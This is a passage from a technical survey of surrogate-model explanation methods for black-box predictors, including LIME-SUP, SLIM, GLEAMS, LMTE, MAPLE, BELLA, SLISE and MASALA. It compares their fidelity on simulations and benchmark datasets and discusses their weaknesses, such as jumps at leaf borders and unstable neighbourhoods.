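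In the running example, the derivatives are 1 + 2x₂ and 2x₁ + 2x₂. Since x₂ appears in both, splitting on it at 0 removes 42% of their total variance, while splitting on x₁ removes 21%. The D variant therefore chooses the same split as the R variant. In the upper leaf, the average derivative with respect to x₂ is 0.80, whereas the regression slope was 1.10. Both are correct, but they differ because the regression gives more influence to points far from the leaf's centre, where the parabola's slope differs most from its average.

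Backpropagation gives the derivatives of a neural network, but boosted trees have no useful derivatives because their output changes only in steps. Hu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to imitate the boosted trees and differentiate that network instead. They report that this worked reasonably well.

The tree then partitions the slopes of the network that imitates the boosted model. If the network smooths over a real jump in the boosted model, LIME-SUP-D may miss it, so the analyst should measure the network's fidelity before trusting the splits. Hu and colleagues generally found that LIME-SUP-R fitted better and was easier to interpret, but LIME-SUP-D is much faster when derivatives are already available.

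### A simulation in which each split has a job

Hu and colleagues tested both variants on 50,000 simulated observations of a yes/no outcome, whose log-odds were

−1 + 0.5x₁ + 1.5 · max(0, x₂ − 1) − 0.5x₃² + 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆).

The six features were independent standard normal variables. The black box was a boosted tree model trained on half the data, and the surrogate had to match its predicted log-odds. A LIME-SUP-R tree of depth three, with eight leaves, split on x₃ at the root, on x₄ at the second level and on x₂ at the third.

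The formula shows why this order makes sense. Each term has some variance that a single linear regression can't reproduce, and a well-placed split removes much of it. The figures below assume splits at 0 for x₃ and x₄ and at 1 for x₂.

| Term | Split that recovers it | Missed before the split | Missed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x₁ | None needed | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5x₃² | Root, on x₃ | 0.50 | 0.06 |
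| 0.5x₄(x₅ + x₆) | Second level, on x₄ | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1.5 · max(0, x₂ − 1) | Third level, on x₂ | 0.10 | 0 |

The total variance of the formula is 1.40, so the eight leaves should reach an R² of about 0.83. On test data, R² was 0.831 for the R variant and 0.830 for the D variant, which found almost the same splits.

The leaf coefficients match the formula too. The coefficient on x₁ is near 0.5 in every leaf, and the coefficient on x₂ is near 0 or 1.5, depending on which side of the threshold the leaf is on. The coefficients on x₅ and x₆ are low on one side of the x₄ split and high on the other.

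The coefficient on x₄ is about the same in all the leaves, and by the formula it should be close to zero, because x₅ and x₆ average zero. A reader who looks only at the coefficients would conclude that x₄ hardly matters, even though it determines the effects of x₅ and x₆. To judge a feature's importance, the reader has to consider the rule and the coefficients together.

### How much LIME-SUP gained over clustering

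The baseline in these experiments was KLIME, which the software company H2O.ai published in 2017. KLIME clusters the inputs with K-means and fits a linear model in each cluster. For inputs outside the clusters, it uses a model of the whole dataset, according to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020). The clusters depend only on how close inputs are to one another, not on the black box's outputs.

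Hu and colleagues wrote their own versions of KLIME with three ways of measuring distance and gave each the same number of regions as LIME-SUP. These are the R² values on test data:

| Data | LIME-SUP-R | LIME-SUP-D | KLIME, Euclidean | KLIME, Mahalanobis | KLIME, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.679 | 0.666 | 0.621 |
| Personal loans | 0.754 | 0.727 | 0.588 | 0.559 | 0.587 |
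| Home lending | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.962 |

The personal loan data had about 37,000 observations and more than 500 variables, of which the surrogates used 24. The tree had a maximum depth of four before pruning. For home lending, Hu and colleagues sampled one million observations from 200 million and used seven features and eight leaves. Both black boxes were boosted tree models that predicted loan outcomes.

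Compared with the best KLIME version, LIME-SUP-R lowered the mean squared error by 34% on the home lending data, 40% on the personal loans and 47% in the simulation. The home lending gain is small in absolute terms only because KLIME's clusters already fitted well. LIME-SUP-R also had a lower error than KLIME inside KLIME's clusters. LIME-SUP-D was less consistent and did worse than KLIME in some regions of the home lending data.

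The simulation is a hard case for KLIME because its inputs don't form clusters. The two loan datasets are a fairer test, but they are proprietary, so outsiders can't check whether other settings would have helped KLIME.

#### What "0.27 to 0.83" compares

Hu and colleagues also write that a tree of only three layers improved R² from 0.27 to 0.83. The 0.27 is most likely the R² of the single regression at the root, since their tree diagram gives each node's R² before splitting, and one linear regression on the formula's six features would have an R² of about 0.22. It can't be KLIME's R², which was never below 0.621 in the simulation.

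KLIME's eight clusters, chosen without using the black box, raise R² from 0.27 to 0.68. Supervised splitting raises it further to 0.83, so the clusters alone achieve almost three quarters of the total improvement.

These numbers don't measure how LIME-SUP compares with LIME. LIME fits a new regression around each input, so it could be more faithful there than the linear model in a leaf that covers an eighth of the data, or less faithful if its neighbourhood is wide or its samples are poor.

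The overall R² can also overstate how well the individual explanations fit. In the home lending data, R² within the leaves ranged from 0.88 to 0.97, while the R² of the whole tree was 0.975. The overall figure includes differences in average prediction between leaves, which don't help a reader who wants to know what would happen to one borrower inside a leaf. An explanation should include the R² of its own leaf.

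### Curves in the leaves

A tree with a linear model in each leaf needs splits to capture both the curved effects of single features and the interactions between features. *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents SLIM, a successor to LIME-SUP that puts an additive model in each leaf. The additive models capture the curved effects, so the splits can be used for interactions.

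In a simulation with ten features and no interactions, SLIM pruned its tree to a single leaf, which matched the black box with an R² of 0.998. When the simulation included several interactions, the tree had 32 leaves and an R² of 0.992. Pruning it to 12 leaves lowered R² only to 0.985 but raised the mean squared error from 0.071 to 0.123, an increase of 73%.

SLIM also shows why each split was useful by comparing every feature's curve before and after the split and reporting each feature's share of the total change. For a model of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, the first split separated working days from other days, and the hour of the day accounted for more than 98% of the change. Rentals peak during the morning and early evening commutes on working days, and between 10 am and 4 pm on other days. Splitting the working days again by temperature gave three leaves and an R² of 0.986.

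Fitting a linear model in each leaf makes the search for splits slower. With 100 features and 50 thresholds each, every node has 5,000 candidate splits and 10,000 regressions to fit, one on each side of each split. A least-squares fit requires only certain sums of products over the points, so SLIM computes these sums once for each interval between thresholds and adds them up for either side of a split, without going back to the data.

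### Smooth interactions and unstable trees

Linear leaves work best when the slopes change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. When a slope changes gradually, the tree has to approximate the change in steps. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measured this effect on data generated from the formula x₁ + 4x₂ + 3x₂x₃, where each feature was uniform between −1 and 1. The black box was a regression with the correct interaction term. SLIM with linear leaves reached an R² of 0.963 with about two leaves, but took about 16 to reach 0.999.

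These numbers arise because cutting the range of x₃ into k equal parts leaves 1/k² of the interaction's variance unexplained, so the error falls by three quarters each time the number of leaves doubles. A tree with sixteen leaves and four coefficients per leaf has 64 coefficients, while a single regression that includes the product x₂x₃ would be exact with five. Herbinger and colleagues therefore suggest considering models with explicit interactions when many numerical features interact smoothly.

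They also compared SLIM with GUIDE, MOB and CTree, three other algorithms for growing such trees. These use a statistical test to choose the feature to split on before they look for a threshold. In a scenario with four subgroups, SLIM and GUIDE consistently found a tree with four leaves. MOB and CTree split on the feature whose slope varied instead of the features that caused it to vary, and produced trees with many more leaves and a worse fit. This may also explain why Hu and colleagues did not rely on MOB's test alone.

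On the smooth interaction, MOB and CTree gave more consistent trees than SLIM. Over 100 repetitions with new data, SLIM's tree had between 5 and 16 leaves at one setting of its stopping rule, while CTree's had between 13 and 17 at all its settings. The size of SLIM's explanation can therefore depend heavily on the sample. Hu and colleagues argue that trees are more stable when fitted to a black box's outputs than to the original, noisier outcomes. That may be true, but the trees can still be unstable.

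*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of 12 ways of summarising random forests, using 11 simulations and 67 benchmark datasets. SLIM reproduced the forest's predictions best overall for numerical outcomes, while a method that extracts rules from the forest's own trees did best for classification.

Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can match a forest's predictions while using different features. For example, when two features are nearly identical, the tree may split on one while the forest relies on the other. Querying the forest with only one of the two features changed will reveal this mismatch, but comparing predictions on ordinary data won't.

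### GLEAMS: covering the space without training data

LIME-SUP needs the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) needs only a range for each feature. It fills the box defined by these ranges with points from a Sobol sequence, a standard way of spreading points evenly. It then queries the black-box model at each point and grows a tree with a linear model in each leaf.

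To find a split, GLEAMS fits one regression to the whole cell. For each feature, it sorts the points by that feature and keeps a running sum of the regression's errors, each multiplied by the point's feature values. The sum stays near zero if the regression fits well throughout, but if the slopes change, errors of the same sign accumulate and the peak of the sum marks the candidate threshold. GLEAMS splits on the feature with the highest peak. It stops splitting a cell when the cell's regression has an R² above 0.95 or the cell contains too few points.

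The cell's borders show how far the coefficients apply, which LIME doesn't report. A user can also answer what-if questions with GLEAMS by moving one feature through neighbouring cells and reading the surrogate's prediction in each. For example, moving a slider for a house's living area immediately shows the estimated change in price, without new calls to the black box.

Visani and colleagues first checked the method on two artificial functions made of linear pieces in rectangular cells, and it recovered both. On real data they did not report R². They measured whether the features with the largest coefficients were also the ones whose variation within the cell changed the prediction most, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement:

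| Data and black box | LIME | SHAP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, boosted trees | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Wine, neural network | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| House prices, boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| House prices, neural network | 0.63 | 0.82 | −0.19 |
| Parkinson's disease, boosted trees | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's disease, neural network | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

GLEAMS beats LIME on the wine data and on all the boosted trees, but its ranking is useless for the neural networks on the other two datasets. The test should have favoured GLEAMS, because it varied each feature within GLEAMS's own cells. Visani and colleagues blame the larger number of features and expect that more points would help. (They give the number of points as 15, which is presumably an exponent, since 2¹⁵ is 32,768.)

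Adding more points helps only up to a limit, because splitting each of 20 features just once would produce over a million cells. Evenly spread points also include many combinations that never occur, such as a large house with a tiny living area, and the tree uses some of its splits to fit the black box there. LIME-SUP avoids this by using real data. GLEAMS also assumes that all features are continuous, which rules out much of the data used in lending.

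### LMTE: a linear model tree around one input

The same kind of tree can serve as a local surrogate in LIME's sense, fitted to points near a single input. *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (Lahiri and Edakunni, 2020) presents such a method, LMTE (Linear Model Tree based Explanation), developed at American Express.

1. Find the K training examples closest to the input.
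2. Train a generative network called CTGAN on them. One part of the network invents new rows of data and another tries to tell them from real ones, until the invented rows resemble the originals.
3. Generate a larger set of synthetic neighbours and query the black box on each.
4. Fit a linear model tree to the results. For classification, the leaves contain logistic regressions, so their coefficients describe changes in log-odds.
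5. Report the conditions on the input's path through the tree, which they call the context, and the coefficients in its leaf.

The generator should preserve relationships between features that LIME's independent sampling breaks, such as high incomes going with high credit limits. However, Lahiri and Edakunni used only 20 nearest neighbours when they compared LMTE's surrogate with those of other methods, and that is very little data for training a neural network. The network must also be retrained for every input explained.

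In the lending example, the black box is a random forest trained on 10,000 loans from the loan platform LendingClub, with 75 numerical features. For an applicant who had opened 24 accounts in the past 24 months and had a credit utilisation of 78, LMTE returned the rule "more than 3.5 accounts opened and utilisation at most 81.4", along with the five most influential features in that leaf.

If the applicant's utilisation rose above 81.4 and everything else stayed the same, the neighbouring leaf's regression would apply, and different features would rank highest. A single linear surrogate can't show that the reasons for a decision would change.

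But the applicant's utilisation is only 3.4 points below the threshold. If another run of the generator moved the threshold below 78, the same applicant would get the other leaf's explanation. The coefficients may be unstable too. With the 500 synthetic points used in the paper's other experiments and three leaves of equal size, each regression would have about 170 points for 76 coefficients, so the ranking of features would depend strongly on the penalty. An analyst could check both problems by running LMTE several times and seeing how often the threshold and the top features change.

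### Jumps at the leaf borders

Each leaf has its own regression, so the predictions of neighbouring leaves rarely match at their shared border. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation of SLIM, since two nearly identical inputs on different sides of a border can get quite different predictions.

In the running example, the two leaves meet at x₂ = 0. At x₁ = 0.5, the surrogate predicts −0.09 just below the border and 0.71 just above it, while the black box gives 0.5 on both sides. The gap closes at x₁ = 0, so the two leaves give the same prediction at the origin, but their slopes still differ. The slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 0.20 and −1.10 in the lower leaf and 1.80 and 1.10 in the upper leaf, while the true slopes at the origin are 1 and 0. Either leaf alone would mislead someone who wants to know how small changes from the origin affect the black box's output.

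As with constant leaves, a local tree's best split often passes close to the explained input. A tree for the whole space can also have splits close to many inputs. With the eight leaves of the LIME-SUP simulation, about a fifth of all inputs lie within a tenth of a standard deviation of a threshold on their path.

The analyst can check whether a jump is real by querying the black box just on either side of the border, with the other features fixed. If the output changes by about as much as the surrogate's, the threshold belongs in the explanation. If it barely changes, the jump comes from the surrogate, and she can show both leaves or, when the input is very close to the border, average their slopes. At the origin, averaging gives the correct slopes, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

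She could also blend the leaves, shifting the weight gradually from one regression to the other across the border. This removes the jump, but multiplying a regression by a weight that depends on x₂ introduces squares and products. Near the border, where the reader needs the surrogate's slopes, neither leaf's coefficients give them.

Other surrogates avoid the jumps. The MARS surrogates of Shrestha and colleagues use hinge functions, so the slope changes at each knot but the prediction doesn't jump. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) learns a function that gives each input its own linear transformation of the features, then trains a single surrogate on the transformed values, without dividing the input space into regions. The explanation for each input is linear, although the function as a whole is not. Because this method has no leaves, however, it doesn't give the reader a rule for where the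 coefficients apply.

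## MAPLE and other methods that learn the neighbourhood

MAPLE keeps LIME's linear surrogate but fits it to different points. A distance kernel counts a step of one standard deviation the same in every feature, even in features the black box ignores. MAPLE instead grows a random forest on the black box's outputs and treats two points as near if the trees tend to put them in the same leaf. The resulting supervised neighbourhood is narrow along features that change the output and wide along the rest. LIME-SUP's leaves are also supervised neighbourhoods, but they come from a single tree, while MAPLE averages over many trees, so most of its neighbourhoods' borders are gradual.

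*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, concludes from MAPLE that locality in general is a modelling assumption, because someone has to decide which altered inputs should count as alternatives to x.

A linear model can't represent curvature or interactions, however well its neighbourhood is chosen. In the running example, f = x₁ + x₂² + 2x₁x₂ at the origin, any neighbourhood that is symmetric in both features gives the same misleading slopes as LIME, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

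### How MAPLE builds an explanation

1. Query the black box on every training point and grow a random forest that predicts its outputs.
2. Find the leaf that contains x in each tree. Divide a weight of 1 equally among the training points in that leaf, then average each point's weight over all the trees. This scheme is called SILO (Supervised Local modeling) and dates from 2016.
3. Rank the features with DStump, a score from 2017. A feature's score is the total error reduction from the trees whose first split uses that feature.
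4. Fit the surrogate with the best feature, then the best two, and so on. Keep the number of features, d, that gives the most accurate predictions on validation points.
5. Fit a linear regression on those d features by weighted least squares.

Suppose the forest has two trees. In the first, x shares a leaf with training points 1 and 2, and in the second with points 2, 3 and 4.

| Training point | Weight in tree 1 | Weight in tree 2 | Average |
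|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.167 |

The forest's own prediction for x averages the outputs using these weights. Suppose the points have feature values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the black box doubles the feature, and x is 1.8. The forest predicts 4.5, because most of the weight lies above x. The regression finds the slope of 2 and correctly predicts 3.6.

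*Local Linear Forests* (2018) uses forest weights in the same way, though for prediction, and adds a ridge penalty. *Linear Aggregation in Tree-based Estimators* (2019) describes the two methods as closely related. The penalty would also be useful in MAPLE, since a regression on many features can have too few points. One way to check for this is to compute 1 / Σw², the number of equally weighted points that would carry the same information. Here it is 3.4, barely enough to fit a slope and an intercept.

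DStump's theoretical guarantee assumes an additive model. DStump scores only first splits, so it misses pure interactions such as f = x₁x₂, and it ranks the features involved arbitrarily relative to irrelevant ones. A greedy tree can miss these interactions too. In the running example with s = 0.5, the best first split on x₁ removes about four times as much error as the best one on x₂, so x₂ gets a score of zero if every tree considers both features at the root.

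### The black-box test against LIME

Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE in 2018 on a support vector regression, a smooth non-linear model, trained on eight datasets from the UCI repository. They averaged the off-point RMSE over 25 trials with σ = 0.1. All variables, including the response, had a variance of one.

| Dataset | Features | LIME | MAPLE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autompgs | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 | −47% |
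| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 | −33% |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 | −44% |
| Winequality-red | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 | −31% |
| Day | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 | −30% |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 | −7% |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 | −4% |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 | +27% |

MAPLE cut the error by 30% to 47% on the five datasets with at most 15 features and made little difference on the other three. The difference on Crimes was not statistically significant.

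The errors are still large in absolute terms. The constant explanation g(x′) = f(x) has an off-point RMSE of roughly σ times the length of the black box's gradient. For a linear function of independent, standardised features with output variance 1, that length is 1, so the constant's RMSE would be σ, or 0.1. The constant would do worse than MAPLE's 0.206 on Housing only if the gradient were about twice as long. Correlated features can produce steeper gradients, but the constant would probably have beaten both methods on several of these datasets.

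This is probably because MAPLE's surrogate does not match the black box's output at x itself. When Plumb and colleagues used MAPLE to explain its own predictions, where the error at x is zero by construction, the off-point RMSE on Housing was only 0.07.

A third baseline, a linear regression on many points sampled from the neighbourhood, would have made the comparison more informative. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, point out that when the neighbourhood is a known Gaussian, an analyst can draw as many points from it as she likes and label them with the black box. With enough points, the regression has the lowest off-point error of any linear surrogate. LEMON samples in much this way. MAPLE can't beat that regression on this measure, so the argument for using MAPLE has to be that it explains how the black box behaves on real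 data.

### What happens in a wider neighbourhood

At σ = 0.25, MAPLE did significantly better than LIME on Autompgs, Happiness, Housing and Winequality-red. LIME did significantly better on Communities, Crimes and Music, the three datasets with the most features.

Plumb and colleagues reply that this neighbourhood is too wide to count as local in high dimensions. With many features, at least one is likely to fall outside the interval that holds 95% of neighbours in a single dimension. They add that nearest-neighbour methods often use only a small, fixed number of neighbours.

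This reply is weak. With 103 independent draws, the chance that at least one falls outside its 95% interval is over 99%, but it is just as high at σ = 0.1. The neighbourhood is also small compared with the distances between data points. With 103 standardised features, a neighbour drawn at σ = 0.25 typically lies 2.5 units from x, while two random data points are about 14 units apart. MAPLE fits its regression to real data points, most of which are probably farther from x than the neighbours that Plumb and colleagues consider too distant.

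The wider test is also more sensitive to errors in the surrogate's slopes, which are the part of the explanation that people read. Off-point error combines the surrogate's error at x with the error in its slopes, and σ multiplies only the slope error. Increasing σ from 0.1 to 0.25 makes the slopes' contribution to the squared error about six times as large. LIME's wins at σ = 0.25 therefore suggest that MAPLE's slopes were less accurate than LIME's on the datasets with many features. MAPLE had little data on these datasets. Communities, for example, provided about 1,000 training points, and MAPLE uses only those that share leaves with x.

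### Using the neighbourhood to detect thresholds

Suppose the black box outputs 1 when x₁ > 0 and 0 otherwise. Nearly every tree will split at 0, so the neighbourhood of a point with x₁ just above 0 contains only points where x₁ > 0. The regression fits these points perfectly with an intercept of 1 and a slope of 0, so the reader concludes that x₁ has no effect.

The problem appears when error is measured at points around the one being explained. If x₁ is 0.1 and σ is 0.1, 16% of the neighbours fall below the jump, where the explanation is wrong by 1. Its RMSE is 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the best linear surrogate on the same neighbours. A supervised neighbourhood can make a linear explanation less accurate near a threshold.

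MAPLE's weights can at least warn the analyst. Plumb and colleagues propose two checks for each feature:

- **Is the neighbourhood off-centre?** Draw a boxplot of the feature's values among the weighted training points. If x lies near one end, there is probably a jump nearby.
- **Does the neighbourhood shift abruptly?** Move the feature across its range in small steps, sampling the other features, and redraw the boxplot at each step. If the boxes keep the same boundaries for several steps and then suddenly change, the feature probably has a threshold.

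Suppose a model's output is a step function of a feature x that ranges from 0 to 1, with the step at 0.5. The ideal neighbourhood runs from 0 to 0.5 when x is 0.45, and from 0.5 to 1 when x is 0.55, so its centre moves from 0.25 to 0.75 while x moves by 0.1. If the output were linear in x, the centre would move by about as much as x.

Plumb and colleagues demonstrated the checks on three artificial functions: a line, a steep S-curve and a step. Each dataset had 200 points and five features, of which only the first affected the output. They fitted a random forest, explained it with MAPLE, and drew box plots of the first feature for the 20 most influential training points. The boxes shifted smoothly with x for the line and fell into separate ranges for the step. For the S-curve, they fell into two main ranges, with one intermediate box at the steep section.

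This shows that the checks can work under simple conditions, but Plumb and colleagues did not count missed thresholds or false alarms. False alarms seem likely, because even for the line the neighbourhoods were off-centre near the ends of the feature's range, and neighbourhoods along a skewed feature such as income could look off-centre almost anywhere. A suspected threshold therefore needs the same direct check against the black box as a jump at a leaf border.

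### Long explanations that can miss the prediction

MAPLE chooses d for accuracy alone, so its explanations can be long. In the 2018 experiments where MAPLE with a random forest predicted the real outcomes, it used on average 54 of 103 features on Communities and 6.4 of 8 on Autompgs, but only 5.6 of 70 on Music and 2.5 of 15 on Day. Every input gets the same d features, including any that have no effect near x, because DStump ranks features for the whole dataset.

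Later tests by other groups found the same problem. Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023) compared MAPLE with their own method, *BELLA*, on 12 regression datasets, using a neural network as the black box. On a dataset about superconductors, MAPLE used all 81 features, while BELLA used 14 on average.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) tested MAPLE on inputs converted to yes/no features. They require an explanation to have at most k non-zero weights and to match the black box's output exactly at x, which they call anchoring. MAPLE consistently exceeded the limit on weights and frequently violated anchoring. LIME kept to the limit but systematically failed to match the output at x.

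Their main measure is relevance error, which is a quarter of the average squared difference between f(z) and f(x) over inputs z to which the explanation gives the same score as x. They report that their explanations consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME's and MAPLE's. The result doesn't transfer directly to numerical data, because a tree can split a yes/no feature in only one way, which leaves MAPLE's forest less to learn. Capping MAPLE's d at k would also have made the comparison fairer.

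The finding about anchoring is consistent with the large errors in the 2018 test. The analyst can correct the anchoring by subtracting x from every training point and f(x) from every output, then fitting the weighted regression without an intercept. The surrogate then passes exactly through the prediction at x.

Anchoring can slightly worsen the fit elsewhere. In the running example, the anchored surrogate at the origin is x₁ instead of s² + x₁, and its RMSE is 8% higher. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME sometimes fitted the neighbourhood better than their explanations did, which they attributed to LIME not having to match f(x).

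### Reusing one dataset for every explanation

MAPLE reweights the same training data for each input, whereas LIME can draw new points. MAPLE's regressions may therefore overfit that data, especially when only a few points carry much weight. Li and colleagues studied how well such explanations work at points outside the dataset.

They measure error by how well explanations made at points x′ near a real data point x predict the black box at x, which they call mirrored neighbourhood fidelity. This always tests explanations at real points, whereas the off-point error of 2018 makes the explanation at a real point but tests it at artificial neighbours, which may not resemble anything in the data.

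For a fixed black box and a sample of m points, they prove that with high probability

error on new points ≤ error on the sample + O(ρ · R · ln m).

R measures how easily the surrogate family can fit random noise, and for linear models it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they all coincide to √m if they are completely separate.

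In a simple setting where each neighbourhood covers a share q of the data, ρ is 1/√q. ρR is then proportional to 1/√(qm), where qm is the number of sample points in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 points and neighbourhoods that cover 1% of them, the risk of overfitting is similar to that of a regression on 100 points, apart from the logarithm. If the neighbourhoods don't overlap, the bound guarantees nothing, and Li and colleagues warn that this can happen with high-dimensional data such as images.

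The theorem supports MAPLE only indirectly, because it requires the neighbourhoods to be learned from separate data, and MAPLE uses the same points to grow the forest and fit the regression. Splitting the data would satisfy this condition but leave fewer points for each task. The bound also applies to average fidelity, so the explanation of a particular input could still be poor. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) had earlier given a bound on the average fidelity of linear explanations fitted by ordinary least squares.

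In experiments with neural networks on UCI datasets, Li and colleagues fitted linear explanations to one half of the held-out data and tested them on the other. As they widened the neighbourhoods, the error rose steadily on the half used for fitting. On the test half, the error fell over some range of widths, and on most datasets the gap between the two errors narrowed. So when explanations depend on a limited dataset, the smallest neighbourhood does not always give the most faithful explanation. In MAPLE, the analyst can widen the neighbourhood by requiring more points in each leaf.

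### Other ways to choose the points

BELLA, SLISE and MASALA also fit linear surrogates to real data, each with its own rule for choosing the points. *Explaining any black box model using real data* (Björklund, Henelius and colleagues, 2023) compares SLISE with LIME and SHAP, and *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) presents the MASALA method.

| Method | Points that the surrogate fits | Exact at x? |
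|---|---|---|
| MAPLE | Those that share forest leaves with x, weighted by how often and how exclusively | No |
| BELLA | The nearest ones, as many as give the best guaranteed fit | No |
| SLISE | The largest set that lies close to one line through x | Yes |
| MASALA | Those in the same linear region as x for every feature | No |

#### BELLA: growing the neighbourhood while the fit holds

BELLA sorts the data by distance from x and fits a sparse linear regression to the nearest points, starting with twice as many points as features. It then adds points and refits until it has covered the whole dataset. For each neighbourhood size, it computes a score similar to R² and subtracts a margin of error that shrinks as points are added. It keeps the neighbourhood with the highest result, so it can choose a larger one even if the regression fits slightly worse there.

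In one example, a neural network valued a telecom customer at $551. BELLA's equation had four features, gave $558, and applied to 476 other customers.

Radulovic and colleagues report these averages over the 12 datasets:

| Measure | LIME | MAPLE | BELLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error at x, normalised (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Share of the data an explanation covers | 4% | 25% | 50% |
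| Similarity between explanations of five close neighbours | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

MAPLE has the lowest error, but only at x, where a constant explanation would score perfectly. The coverage figures include every point that a method assigns to an explanation, whether or not the explanation is accurate for that point.

BELLA's score can also favour neighbourhoods that are too large. Suppose the black box is a straight line with small ripples. As the neighbourhood grows, the error from the ripples stays the same while the outputs spread out, so the score rises even though the surrogate ignores the ripple at x. On a dataset about wind, BELLA's neighbourhoods covered 100% of the data. It effectively gave every input the same global regression, so its similarity score of 0.99 on that dataset does not count in its favour.

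The search also takes time. BELLA needed a median of 1.6 seconds per explanation, and 242 seconds on the superconductor data, compared with 0.02 seconds for MAPLE.

#### SLISE: the largest set that fits one line

SLISE looks for a surrogate that passes through x and comes within a tolerance ε of the black box's output on as many data points as possible. It ignores the remaining points, however badly the surrogate fits them. Finding the best set of points exactly is computationally intractable, so SLISE starts with an easier, smoothed version of the problem and gradually reduces the smoothing.

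SLISE makes this choice without using distance from x. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the black box outputs the feature's value except between −0.2 and 0.2, where it outputs 0. At x = 0 with ε = 0.05, a line with a slope of 1 fits 85% of the points, while a flat line fits only 20%. SLISE would report a slope of 1, although small changes from x have no effect on the output. A smaller ε wouldn't help here. The analyst can catch the error by checking whether the points nearest to x belong to the chosen set.

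Björklund and colleagues measured coverage as the share of data points at which the explanation's prediction is within 0.1 of the black box's output. This is a better measure than BELLA's because it checks accuracy. SLISE had the best coverage, which is expected because it maximises nearly the same quantity. It was also generally the best at predicting the black box's output for x's nearest neighbour. LIME's error at x was sometimes larger than that of a single linear model for the whole dataset. On two datasets with few points relative to the number of features, SLISE's explanations varied between runs. The comparison did not include MAPLE.

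The strongest case for using real data comes from an example in particle physics. A neural network classifies jets, sprays of particles from a collision, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Changing one measurement at random can create a jet that violates conservation of energy. The network's training data contained no such jets, so its output for them is little evidence of how it classifies real ones. Real data is less suitable for someone who wants to know how the black box responds to unusual inputs, because the data may contain no such inputs for the surrogate to fit.

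Björklund and colleagues also tested a SLISE explanation which indicated that a horizontal line at the bottom of an image made a network more likely to classify a handwritten digit as a 2. When they drew only that line, the network gave a 66.3% probability that it was a 2.

#### MASALA: regions where each feature looks linear

For each feature, MASALA plots the black box's predictions against the feature, estimates the local slope around each data point, and groups points with similar slopes, feature values and local density. The surrogate for x is a linear regression on the points that share x's group for every feature. The groups are fixed in advance, so repeated runs give identical explanations.

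MASALA can miss interactions. For f = x₁x₂ with independent features centred on zero, the predictions show no trend when plotted against either feature, so the slopes provide no basis for separating the points.

MASALA can also run out of data, because it sets a minimum size for each feature's groups but not for the set of points that remains after combining them. Anwar and colleagues explained a recurrent neural network that predicts the temperature at Heathrow from nine features. If each feature had three equally full, independent groups, there would be 19,683 combinations for about 14,400 training observations.

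They measured the absolute error at x for 20 inputs and averaged it over five runs. On PHM08, a dataset about the remaining life of jet engines, MASALA's error was 35.94. The next lowest error was 60.53, from CHILLI, a variant of LIME that samples according to the training data. LIME's error was 70.84 at three kernel widths, with identical standard deviations, which suggests that the kernel had given almost every sampled point a negligible weight. This would make LIME a weak baseline in that experiment.

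On the Heathrow data, MASALA's error was 0.50, while LIME's was 0.00 at a width of 0.1 and 0.01 at a width of 0.25. Anwar and colleagues attribute LIME's success to its tiny neighbourhoods. Both tests measured error only at x, so they don't show which method describes the surrounding region better.

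## Testing whether a richer surrogate really fits better

A linear surrogate can fit badly for reasons unrelated to linearity. The sample may lie in the wrong place, the kernel may leave almost no usable points, the analyst may have made too few queries, or a cap on features may exclude some that matter. If a richer surrogate is also fitted to a better sample, its better fit may be due to the sample. The analyst should therefore fix these problems in the linear surrogate before comparing it with other families.

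### Samples in the wrong place

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018) describes LIME as sampling from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, wherever x lies, so only the kernel makes the fit local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues used LIME to explain a random forest trained on two interlocking crescents of points. For three inputs in different parts of the plane, LIME's surrogate boundaries had similar slopes, although the forest's nearest boundary ran in a different direction at each.

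They proposed sampling around the decision boundary instead:

1. Search in growing spheres around x until a point turns up that the black box puts in another class.
2. Sample uniformly from a sphere centred on that point.
3. Fit a linear surrogate to the black box's labels there.

They scored each surrogate by its AUC on points from a small sphere around x. The AUC is the probability that the surrogate ranks a random point of one class above a random point of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

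| Data | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Boundary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
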